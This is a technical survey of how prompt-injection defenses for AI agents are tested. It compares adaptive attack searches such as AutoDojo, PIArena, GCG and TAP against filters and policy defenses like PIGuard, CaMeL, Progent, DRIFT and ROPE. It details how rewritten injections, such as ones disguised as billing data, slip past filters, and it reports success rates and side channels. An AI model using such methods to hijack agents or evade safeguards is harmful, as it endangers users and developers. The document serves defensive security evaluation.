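Test attackers can differ in how much they know about the defense. An attacker may know nothing about it, know roughly what kinds of defense exist, or have studied its design. Tramèr and colleagues had full knowledge of the thirteen image defenses they broke. They read each paper for reasons the defense might fail, then looked for more in the source code, which was available for all thirteen.

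Test attackers also differ in their access to the model, from full white-box access to seeing only the finished text. This access is independent of what they know about the defense. An attacker can have the weights of an open model without knowing that a company has put a filter in front of it, or can know a published defense in detail while the model behind it stays private.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows the exact request and the contents of the environment from one who must write a single text that works whatever the user asks. Someone who plants an injection in a hotel review is normally the second kind of attacker.

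Finally, the threat model has to specify what feedback the attacker gets and how many times it can try, which is its query budget. The feedback can range from a count of successes to the agent's full output and a filter's internal scores.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the dispute over it

Kerckhoffs's principle, which the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, is the assumption that attackers know everything except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that testers should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. Defenders may still keep a secret if they can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker can find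 it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Developers can easily replace the wording of a defensive prompt, but attackers may be able to extract it, since automated attackers have made models reveal secrets in their prompts. Developers should therefore assume that the attacker has read the prompt.

Nasr and colleagues give the test attacker large computing resources as well as full knowledge. They test whether a defense works, and treat how hard it is to break as a separate question. Ma and colleagues accept this as a valuable worst-case test but say that it shows only whether a defense can be broken in principle. They also object that human involvement makes such attacks hard to reproduce and scale. This objection applies less to the automated search in the twelve-defense study, because Nasr and colleagues say it ran without human guidance and report its results separately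 from those of their human attackers.

The attacker in AutoDojo, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, is much weaker. It has no access to the model's weights, does not know which defense is installed or what the user will ask, and learns only how often each injection succeeds. Ma and colleagues argue that this attacker resembles a real criminal, who can count the payments received but not the failed attempts. Anyone who can post content an agent might read, and can pay to use a strong language model, could mount this attack.

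Carlini and colleagues' guide offers support to both sides. It requires testing against an attacker who knows how the defense works, but it also says that a security defense's threat model should realistically describe some adversary.

A test using an attacker with little knowledge and a small budget is most informative when the attack succeeds, because a better-equipped attacker could succeed too, so the defense is weak under either threat model. If the attack fails, a stronger attacker might still succeed. A test using a well-informed attacker with a large budget is most informative when the attack fails despite a serious effort, which gives some reason to trust the defense against everyone else. If the attack succeeds, ordinary criminals might still be unable to do the same.

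A limit on the test attacker's queries is easier to justify than a limit on its computation. An attacker who has the model's weights can run a long search in private, but attacking a company's internal agent may require a new email for every try, and someone may notice. If the agent is sold to the public, however, the attacker can buy an account and practice on it. The right query limit therefore depends on whether attackers can get their own copy of the agent, and a defense paper should state which case it assumes.

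### AutoDojo's search and its results

AutoDojo uses the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. For each injection task and slot, Ma and colleagues start with injections from existing attacks. They give a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, the five best attempts so far with their success counts. The model generates hypotheses about why these attempts did well or badly and what kind of defense may be active, then writes one new injection. The benchmark places this injection in the slot, runs the agent on the user tasks in which it reads that slot, and counts how often the injection succeeds.

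AutoDojo returns the best new injection after six rounds. Each round produces one new text and tests it on several user tasks, so the agent runs more than six times. The attacker does not try to identify the defense, but the defense affects every count, so the search still adapts to it.

The main tests cover 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because agents in a trial completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases. These are the results for prompt-level defenses and filters with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. "Reminder" adds a sentence before each tool output, telling the agent not to follow instructions in that output. DataFilter is a language model trained to remove injected instructions.

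| Defense | Clean utility | ASR, AgentDojo's template | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

Spotlighting and PromptGuard barely helped even against the template. The static test was most misleading for PIGuard and DataFilter. PIGuard looked perfect and DataFilter looked strong with almost no loss of utility, but six rounds of rewriting got past each of them in more than a quarter of cases.

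AutoDojo did worse than the template in three rows. Ma and colleagues require the search to return a new text, even if one of its starting injections worked better, because they want to measure what the rewriting adds. The higher of the two figures is therefore the fairer estimate of the risk.

AutoDojo's 28.0% ASR against PIGuard was the highest among five models. The ASR was 10.5% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% with GPT-5.4-mini, 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The Haiku result is weak evidence about PIGuard, because AutoDojo succeeded only 1.8% of the time against that model with no defense. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard cut AutoDojo's ASR from 34.7% to 4.6%, but it also cut clean utility from 63.2% to 33.3%. Ma and colleagues ran the evaluation once and advise against drawing conclusions from small differences.

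### Requests that leave decisions to outside text

How easily an attacker succeeds also depends on how much of the task the user leaves to the content the agent reads. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by hand into three categories. In a fully specified request, the user names the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one given in the request. In the second category, the user names the action but leaves details open, such as paying a bill whose amount and account are in a file. In the vaguest requests, the user leaves even the action open, such as asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

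| Test with GPT-4o-mini | Action left open (24 cases) | Details left open (238 cases) | Fully specified (127 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, template | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| DataFilter, AutoDojo | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| PIGuard, AutoDojo | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| Protect AI, AutoDojo | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |

If the agent has to take its instructions or payment details from a document, the attacker's text need not look like an instruction. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained text planted by the attacker. When the attacker used the standard template, PIGuard removed most of it and the attack failed. AutoDojo's version looked like ordinary billing information, so PIGuard left it unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

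The size of the effect is uncertain. The 24 cases in the vaguest category come from only four user tasks, three of them in Slack, while most of the fully specified cases are in the travel environment, where attacks generally did worse. The environments may therefore account for some of the difference. Only banking has all three categories, and the order was the same there. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defense, AutoDojo's ASR fell from 66.7% in the vaguest category to 23.2% in the middle one and 13.9% in the fully specified one, though the 66.7% comes from a single user task.

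AgentDyn has 12 user tasks that leave the action open. Its GitHub and shopping environments fit the pattern, but its everyday-assistant environment did not, because the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent had an ASR above 66% in every category there. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent made similar tool calls whatever the request, and so encountered similar injections.

A benchmark made up mostly of precise requests will thus tend to make filters look better than they would for users who delegate more.

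### Why PIGuard scored 28% in one test and 71% in another

Nasr and colleagues' search attack got past PIGuard in 71% of cases, against 28% for AutoDojo. The tests differ in almost every part of the threat model, as well as in the model and the environments:

| | Ma and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with PIGuard | 28.0% | 71% |
| ASR with no defense | 52.4% | 100% |
| Agent's model | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
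| Environments | Banking, Slack, travel | Slack, travel, workspace |
| Knowledge of the defense | General kinds of defense only | PIGuard's verdict and confidence score for each text |
| Knowledge of the user's task | One text must serve different requests | A separate search for each scenario |
| Feedback from the agent | Number of successes | The agent's outputs and a rating from 1 to 10 by another model |
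| Budget | 6 new texts for each target | Up to 800 queries for each scenario |

The choice of model probably doesn't explain why AutoDojo's figure is lower. AgentDojo's template succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini about twice as often as against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so GPT-4o-mini seems to be the easier target.

The gap is larger than it looks because the two teams did not test the same set of environments. AutoDojo's ASR against PIGuard was 56.3% in banking, 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel. Nasr and colleagues did not test banking. In Slack and travel, which both teams used, AutoDojo succeeded in about 28 of 245 cases, or 11%.

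Ma and colleagues tested some of the differences between attackers by varying their own. Raising the budget from six rounds to twelve increased the ASR against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. Telling the attacker whether it had succeeded on each user task raised the ASR for travel from 8.6% to 15.7%. But when they also revealed why each injection had failed and what score PIGuard gave it, the overall ASR fell to 23.4%, because the attacker's language model focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that no longer persuaded the agent.

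As with Google's adaptive attacks on Gemini, the weakness was in the search, not in the extra information. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the same kind of score and did far better, perhaps because a search of up to 800 queries can keep many candidates and discard those that satisfy only the filter. In the scenarios where they beat PIGuard, the first success came after a median of 46 queries.

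Neither team ran the other's attack, so we don't know how much each difference contributed. Both figures are lower bounds on what the best possible attacker could achieve. The 28% comes from a low-effort attack on an older, susceptible model, and the 71% is closer to the worst case.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the budget. When all attacks had the same number of agent runs, AutoDojo's success rate against DataFilter was 33.4%, compared with 5.7% for the best of four earlier attacks. That budget was smaller than the earlier attacks' developers had used. When Ma and colleagues gave two attacks based on reinforcement learning their published budgets, both improved against nearly every defense, one substantially, but AutoDojo stayed ahead against eight defenses.

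### PIArena

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *PIArena*, a platform that lets researchers run any of its attacks against any of its defenses on a common set of tasks. They built it because developers tested their defenses on different benchmarks, usually with fixed attacks. Its own 13 datasets cover question answering, summarization, retrieval and code. Most tests used the small model Qwen3-4B. The attacker tries to make the model's answer include a phishing link, an advertisement, a false claim that the user has lost access, or a fake system error.

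The platform's adaptive attack is black-box but gets more feedback than AutoDojo's. An attacking model first rewrites the injection in ten styles. If none works, it revises them differently depending on whether the defense caught the injection or the target model ignored it. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. "Plain instruction" is the attacker's request with nothing added, and "template" is a fixed combination of known tricks.

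| Defense | Clean utility | ASR, plain instruction | ASR, template | ASR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 4% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 50% | 58% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 37% | 22% | 58% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| Data Sentinel | 55% | 26% | 12% | 45% |
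| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer, which removes suspected injections from the text, did worse against the plain instruction than against the template, and failed against the adaptive attack. Attention Tracker, a detector that monitors the model's internal attention, stopped nearly every attack but left the model almost useless.

Averages also hide how much a defense's performance can vary between datasets. Data Sentinel preserved 99% utility on one set of short passages, but on a set of questions about long scientific papers, it flagged so many harmless documents that utility fell from 28% to 4%.

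The attacker's goal matters as much as its knowledge. On one question-answering dataset, the plain instruction to add a link to the answer succeeded in 70% of cases against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hofer and colleagues required the agent to carry out a harmful tool call, which is apparently much harder to bring about, and their ASR against GPT-5 was below 5% even with optimized attacks.

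When the attacker wanted the model to give a false answer to the user's question, the planted text could just state the falsehood. As with AutoDojo's vague requests, a filter that looks for instructions has little to detect in such text. The ASR was 81% with or without PIGuard, and SecAlign++ lowered it only to 58%.

Geng and colleagues used a language model to judge success, and found it correct in 98 of 100 samples they checked by hand. A larger limitation is that they ran the adaptive attack only on these text tasks, and used fixed attacks when they connected their defenses to AgentDojo and other agent benchmarks. The 21% for SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta-SecAlign, also depends on the strength of the attack. The attacking model was only Qwen3-4B, and Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign on agent tasks with a stronger model.

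### More access, less success

Hofer and colleagues tested whether an attacker with the model's weights does better than one without them, using 80 pairs of user and injection tasks from AgentDojo and no added defense. They compared GCG, a white-box attack that uses gradient search, with TAP, a black-box attack in which GPT-5 proposed injections and revised the most promising ones after seeing the agent's responses.

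Not knowing the user's task did not lower the average success rate of either GCG or TAP against Qwen3-4B. When one injection had to work across many tasks, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. When the attacker could tailor the injection to a known task, the rates were 23.0% and 44.6%.

GCG did poorly because of its method, not because the attacker had the weights, since an attacker who has them can still run TAP. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-guided choices with random ones and kept everything else the same, the ASR in two environments rose from about 25% to 33%. GCG also took about 22 hours to produce one general-purpose injection, compared with 2.4 hours for TAP.

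TAP's success depended heavily on which model wrote the injections. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini cut the general-purpose attack's ASR on Qwen3-4B from 45.2% to 10.7%. A developer who tested only with GPT-5-mini would have underestimated Qwen3-4B's vulnerability by more than a factor of four.

Attacking models can also refuse to help. In an early version with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of searches ended with an empty text or a refusal instead of an injection, and changes to the setup reduced this to about 23%. An automated test would count these as failed attacks, which would make the defense look stronger than it is.

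Hofer and colleagues also replayed GCG's injections from Qwen3-4B against other models, using 20 task pairs chosen because the injections had worked on Qwen3-4B. The general-purpose injections succeeded 36.0% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running TAP directly against GPT-5 gave an ASR of 4.7%, but over four attempts it hijacked the agent at least once in 30% of the task pairs.

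Weak transfer helps defenders because attackers cannot easily prepare on a small free model and then attack a larger one. It also makes replayed attacks a poor test of GPT-5, since they would have missed most of what the direct search found. The replay used only GCG's largely unreadable strings. Fluent injections might transfer better, although Hofer and colleagues note that the kinds that worked best on Qwen largely failed on GPT-5.

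### Checks for a weak attack

A low ASR can therefore come from a poor search method, a small budget, an inadequate attacking model or plain refusals. Carlini and colleagues compiled checks for this kind of error in tests of image classifiers. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every check. Most of the checks apply to agents, some with changes:

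| What testers should find if the attack is sound | Does the check carry over to agents? |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of iterations does not raise the success rate | Yes, with queries or rounds in place of gradient steps |
| The attack succeeds once the tester removes the defense | Yes |
| A new attack breaks a defense already known to be weak | Yes |
| In each case, the adaptive attack does at least as well as any other | Yes |
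| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | Only partly, because gradient attacks on text are unreliable |
| Random search finds nothing that the main attack missed | Only partly, because random text rarely amounts to an instruction |
| An attack with no limit on changes to the input always succeeds | Not directly, because text has no agreed measure of distance |

AutoDojo did not fully pass the first check. Its ASR against PIGuard was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Results in banking and Slack had leveled off by the sixth round, but most of the gain in travel came later. Nasr and colleagues' search usually leveled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. A search that has leveled off may still have missed successful attacks, since they saw large differences between runs and expect several fresh starts to do better than one long search.

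Running the attack with the defense removed is probably the most useful check for agents, and it takes little effort. If the attack rarely succeeds even then, as with AutoDojo on Claude Haiku 4.5, the tester needs a stronger attack or a more susceptible model before comparing defenses. A similar check is to run the attack against a defense that others have already broken, because an attack that fails there is faulty.

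Counting the stronger attack in each case, as Athalye and colleagues advise, can give a much higher ASR than picking the single best attack. Let *s*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if attack *a* succeeds in case *x* and 0 if it fails. Over *n* cases,

(1/*n*) Σₓ maxₐ *s*(*a*, *x*) ≥ maxₐ (1/*n*) Σₓ *s*(*a*, *x*).

A tester who runs several attacks can count a case as lost if any of them succeeds, or can report only the attack success rate (ASR) of the single best attack. If two attacks each succeed in 40 of 100 cases and never in the same one, the first method gives 80% and the second gives 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the first. The tester can also find where to improve the adaptive attack by looking at cases in which it fails and an old attack works.

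When a white-box attack that uses gradients does worse on an image classifier than a black-box attack without them, Carlini and colleagues take it as strong evidence that the defense is hiding useful gradients. For agents, the same result may mean only that the gradient method is weak, since Hofer and colleagues saw it with no defense present. Nasr and colleagues also consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly. Testing a defense adaptively with only GCG, a gradient attack, therefore shows little.

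For images, an attacker with no limit on changes can replace the picture entirely, so anything short of 100% success means the attack has a bug. The closest equivalent for agents is to give the agent the injection task as if the user had asked for it, which AgentDojo supports. If the agent still can't complete the task, perhaps because it lacks the skill or the check is faulty, no injection could have succeeded. The tester should not credit the defense with stopping one.

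## Testing defenses that restrict what an agent may do

A system-level defense limits which tools the agent may call and which values it may pass to them. Its developers can therefore claim that no wording of an injection will make the agent take certain actions. A filter's developers cannot claim this, because filters, like defensive prompts and trained models, react to an injection's wording.

### How four defenses limit the agent

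Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to Alice, whose address is in the request. The page contains an injected instruction to send the summary to an attacker instead.

CaMeL uses two language models. As Ma and colleagues describe it in the AutoDojo paper, one writes a program from the user's request alone, and the other reads the page but cannot call tools. The program is written in a restricted form of Python, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an analysis of CaMeL's use in companies. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against policies specific to the environment. In the example, the program names Alice as the recipient before either model sees the page.

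*Progent* checks each tool call against rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, to compare the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

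A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that approves all requests or denies them all. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval. In the example, the first rules would let the agent email only Alice.

In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model first uses the user's request to list the expected tool calls and their parameters. The agent may later make a call outside this plan if it only reads data. If the call would change data or contact someone, another model checks whether it fits the user's intent. A further model removes from tool outputs any instructions that conflict with the request.

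*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed list of tools that change something and their sensitive parameters, such as the recipient of a payment. For each task, a model called the router chooses where each sensitive value may come from, such as the request, a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, or the user's own protected records. The router reads only trusted information. Ordinary code then records the origin of everything the agent reads and checks each sensitive value against the router's choice before the tool call runs. For example, if an attacker's address appears only on an untrusted web page, ROPE blocks an email to that address.

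### Why rewording should not matter

ROPE's developers prove this property for their check. Let *C* be the set of trusted texts that a parameter's rule accepts at a given step. ROPE allows a proposed value *v* if *v* appears whole in at least one text in *C*. Now suppose the attacker rewords the injection and the agent proposes the same *v* as before:

- The rule is the same, because the router never reads the injection.
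- *C* is the same, because the code assigns each text an origin from the platform's records without interpreting what the text says.
- The decision depends only on *v*, the rule and *C*, so it is the same too.

The proof holds the proposed value fixed, but a reworded injection can change that value. For example, it might lead the agent to choose the wrong recipient from among those the rule accepts. Some parameters, such as the body of an email, often have no rule about where their values come from. The full guarantee also requires that the platform's identity labels are accurate, no attacker's values get into the protected records, and the list of sensitive parameters is complete.

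### The argument for less adaptive testing

A developer might argue from this kind of design that searching for better injections is unnecessary:

1. The policy allows only what the user's task needs.
2. The policy covers every way in which an injection could do harm.
3. No language model that reads untrusted text decides what to allow while the agent runs.
4. The software enforces the policy as designed.
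5. Rewording an injection therefore gains the attacker nothing.

AutoDojo's tests, in which the attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds, partly support the conclusion. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model:

| Defense | AgentDojo: clean utility | ASR, template | ASR, AutoDojo | AgentDyn: clean utility | ASR, template | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
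| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

Rewriting more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT but barely changed it against the others. It was far more effective than the template against the filter PIGuard, however.

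The change in clean utility varied by model. CaMeL lost 25 to 51 points across five models. Its developers had reported a much smaller gap with OpenAI's o3, which completed 77% of tasks under attack with CaMeL and 84% without it. DRIFT lost 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but gained 3.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Progent lost 3.5 points with GPT-4o-mini and 10.6 with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. ROPE lost 7 points with GPT-4o-mini and 10.5 with GPT-5.4-mini.

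To save money, the study ran its search against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper auxiliary model than the versions in the final test, so a search against the final versions might have done better. Two of the study's authors, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, also worked on both DRIFT and ROPE, so the study is not independent of those two defenses.

### Whether the policy is right

An experiment in the ROPE paper shows how much depends on the policy. Ma and colleagues kept the enforcement code and replaced the router with fixed policies, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn and the standard template:

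| Policy | Clean utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Every value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Default rule for each parameter | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Router chooses for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Any value found in the environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |

The same code stopped every attack under a strict policy but let nearly a third through under a loose one. In the main tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was the router and loosened only 2 default rules over 60 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. When the router was not allowed to loosen any rule, that rate was zero with every router tested, but clean utility was only 15–18% with the three cheaper ones.

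Writing a good policy is hardest when the request does not reveal what the task will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the *AgentDyn* benchmark around such requests, with 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 test cases that include an attack. The agent has to revise its plan as it works and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require this kind of replanning, so a defense can do well there by holding the agent to its first plan. AgentDyn's tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

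With the standard template, the results were:

| Defense | GPT-4o: clean utility | GPT-4o: ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro: clean utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL had an ASR of zero, but the agent completed no tasks, so this result doesn't show whether CaMeL is secure here. CaMeL fixes its program before the agent can discover which steps it needs. Progent can change its rules, but Li and colleagues found that its model assigned the wrong permissions when there were many tools to consider. These errors built up over long tasks until Progent blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT kept more utility because it can approve departures from its plan, though it still relied too heavily on that plan.

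A wrong policy can also block actions the user needs while allowing ones the attacker wants. In AutoDojo's test of Progent on the daily-life tasks, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 1 of 20 user tasks when there was no attack, yet the standard attack template succeeded in 31% of attacked cases.

These benchmarks have no user who can answer questions, which affects the scores. Li and colleagues told agents to finish without asking for confirmation. DRIFT counts a request for the user's approval as a refusal, while Progent's main tests approve every request for more permissions. A real user could let some of the blocked tasks finish, but could also approve an attack.

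### Harm that the policy does not cover

ROPE's developers examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against it in their tests with the standard template. In 23 cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, which involved no tool call. In 21, the harmful content went to a permitted destination, for example as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the other 7, the user had let a sensitive value come entirely from text that the attacker could write. None of these attacks contradicts the proof, because no rule about origin applied to the harmful part.

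Progent has similar limits. Its developers exclude attacks on the agent's text output and attacks that use only the permissions the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

Extending a policy to cover more harm can block legitimate work. In one of ROPE's tests without an attack, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, which it treats as untrusted. The number's origin could not distinguish it from one supplied by an attacker. Among the failed tasks without an attack, ROPE blocked a call in 96, and in 83 of those 96 the legitimate value came only from text that an attacker could have written.

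A rule can cover a harm more fully if someone can list the harmful outputs in advance. This was possible in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the April 2026 study in which an attacker typed messages to a model whose system prompt contained three secrets. A hard-coded output filter blocked any response that contained text from that prompt, so it needed the exact secrets in advance. Only this filter prevented every leak, across a reported 15,000 attacks. (The study also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the exact total is unclear.)

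The filter clearly contributed something, because when the researchers removed the filter from a combination of defenses, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked part of the prompt. But they also scored leaks by searching for exact strings, so, as they acknowledge, a response that paraphrased or encoded a secret could pass the filter and still count as a success for the defense. The study also involved no tool calls. A filter for those would be harder to write, because a developer can list three passwords but not every account that an attacker might use to receive a payment.

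### Language models that decide at run time

DRIFT's developers measured what its run-time models contribute by adding them one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Components | Clean utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Fixed plan, with a model judging departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Both of these, with a model removing injections | 57.3% | 1.4% |

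Letting a model judge departures from the fixed plan recovered 15 points of clean utility but more than doubled the attack success rate (ASR). Removing injections then brought the ASR below that of the fixed plan. The final ASR therefore depends partly on a model recognizing malicious text, which filters fail to do under adaptive attacks.

Li and colleagues tested DRIFT adaptively with one handwritten attack and one generated by PAIR, an existing method in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack. The overall attack success rate (ASR) rose only to about 2%. Both attacks were designed to bypass the model that removes injections. AutoDojo's search, which tests the whole defended agent, was more successful. In the ROPE paper's tests on AgentDyn, it raised the ASR against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B.

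Progent checks each tool call without a language model, but it uses one to propose new rules, and that model reads the attacker's text. Fooling the model cannot give the agent new permissions if Progent denies every request for more, but if Progent approves every request, the model in effect sets the agent's permissions. With all requests approved, Shi and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.0% with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's standard attack, compared with 2.5% for the initial rules alone and 39.9% with no defense. Run-time updates can thus improve security, perhaps because many of them narrow the rules, for instance by limiting messages to one recipient once that recipient is known.

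Progent's developers also attacked the updating model directly, again with automatic approval, and reported ASRs of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, repeated this kind of test in June 2026. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents. They used one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. Their adaptive attack was a single hand-written template meant to make the updating model permit the malicious call. They ran everything three times on a fixed set of AgentDojo cases:

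| Environment | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average ASR | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate of the standard attack by about five-sixths. It also lowered utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

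The lower ASR in the last column is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks, because the attack itself may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the malicious action as routine made the injection less persuasive to the agent. The higher of the two figures, 4.2%, is the better estimate of the risk, as the higher figure was in AutoDojo's tests.

Running the test three times doesn't show how a different attack would do. The small variation between runs shows only that the same template gives similar results on the same tasks. The workspace tasks add nothing to the comparison because the attack never succeeded on them, even without a defense. Data Sentinel also did well in its developers' adaptive tests, but a stronger attack later broke it.

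Progent and DRIFT had already faced adaptive tests by their own developers, so Narisetty and colleagues go too far when they write in their abstract that all such defenses had previously faced only static benchmarks. But no independent test had yet applied the same strong attacks to several of these defenses.

### Whether the software matches the design

A correct policy can still fail if the software enforces it incorrectly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticizes CaMeL's use of Python because some of the language's features make it hard to verify how information moves through a program. These include errors that change which code runs next and code that can inspect itself while it runs. The paper recommends a more limited language designed for security.

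Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers themselves demonstrated two related weaknesses. Both are side channels, ways in which a program's behavior can reveal private data without passing it through a monitored tool call. One depends on errors that the attacker triggers.

ROPE's guarantee also depends on such details. Its code requires a whole match because, if it accepted partial matches, a trusted text containing one web address could authorize a different address contained within the first. ROPE also relies on the platform to authenticate senders, so a mistake there could make an attacker's message look trusted.

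### Where an adaptive test should aim

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and the test covers four targets:

- the deployed monitor, using attacks that the tester optimizes against it
- the labels that record where data came from, if an attacker can influence them
- the people who approve actions
- side channels.

The protocol measures utility and compute use as well as attack success rate, and counts how often the defense asks for approval. The paper's own experiment covered only a small part of this, and the paper names two important tests that remain to be done: a white-box optimized attack, and an attack that achieves its goal using only actions the policy already permits.

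A search for better attack wording reveals more about some defenses than others. It directly tests the models that decide what to allow in DRIFT, and in Progent when requests for more permissions can succeed. Against CaMeL and ROPE, it can still show whether the agent misuses the permissions it has, but it is a poor way to find a missing parameter, a false label or a programming error. Testers have to check for those flaws directly, which includes checking the three conditions behind ROPE's guarantee.

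## Human attackers and tests kept private

An automated attacker can only try what its model will write, and Hofer and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse. People can drop an idea that isn't working, borrow one from another task, or pursue a strategy that a language model would refuse to write. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) make this last point in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark whose attackers are all programs. But people cost more, vary widely in skill, and never run the same test twice.

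### How a red-teaming competition works

Red-teaming a system means attacking it, with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses. In a red-teaming competition, the organizers set up the agents and tasks, and participants write the text that goes into a slot an outsider could control. Nasr and colleagues ran one with more than 500 participants as part of their twelve-defense study. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

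| | Nasr and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 models and five defenses | 13 models, without their providers' filters |
| Scenarios | Pairs of tasks from AgentDojo | 41 new ones: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 in coding, 8 on a graphical screen |
| Hidden from participants | The model's name and any defense | The model's name |
| Success | The agent completes both the injection task and the user task | The agent takes the harmful action and, in most scenarios, conceals it from the user |
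| Judge | AgentDojo's checks, with people deciding appeals | A program for the action and a language model for the reply |
| Prizes | $14,600 for the top seven, plus $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge | $40,000 in total |

Hiding the models' names stops participants from concentrating on a model reputed to be weak. Gray Swan gave each participant a different set of false names and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so the site's default selection was effectively random.

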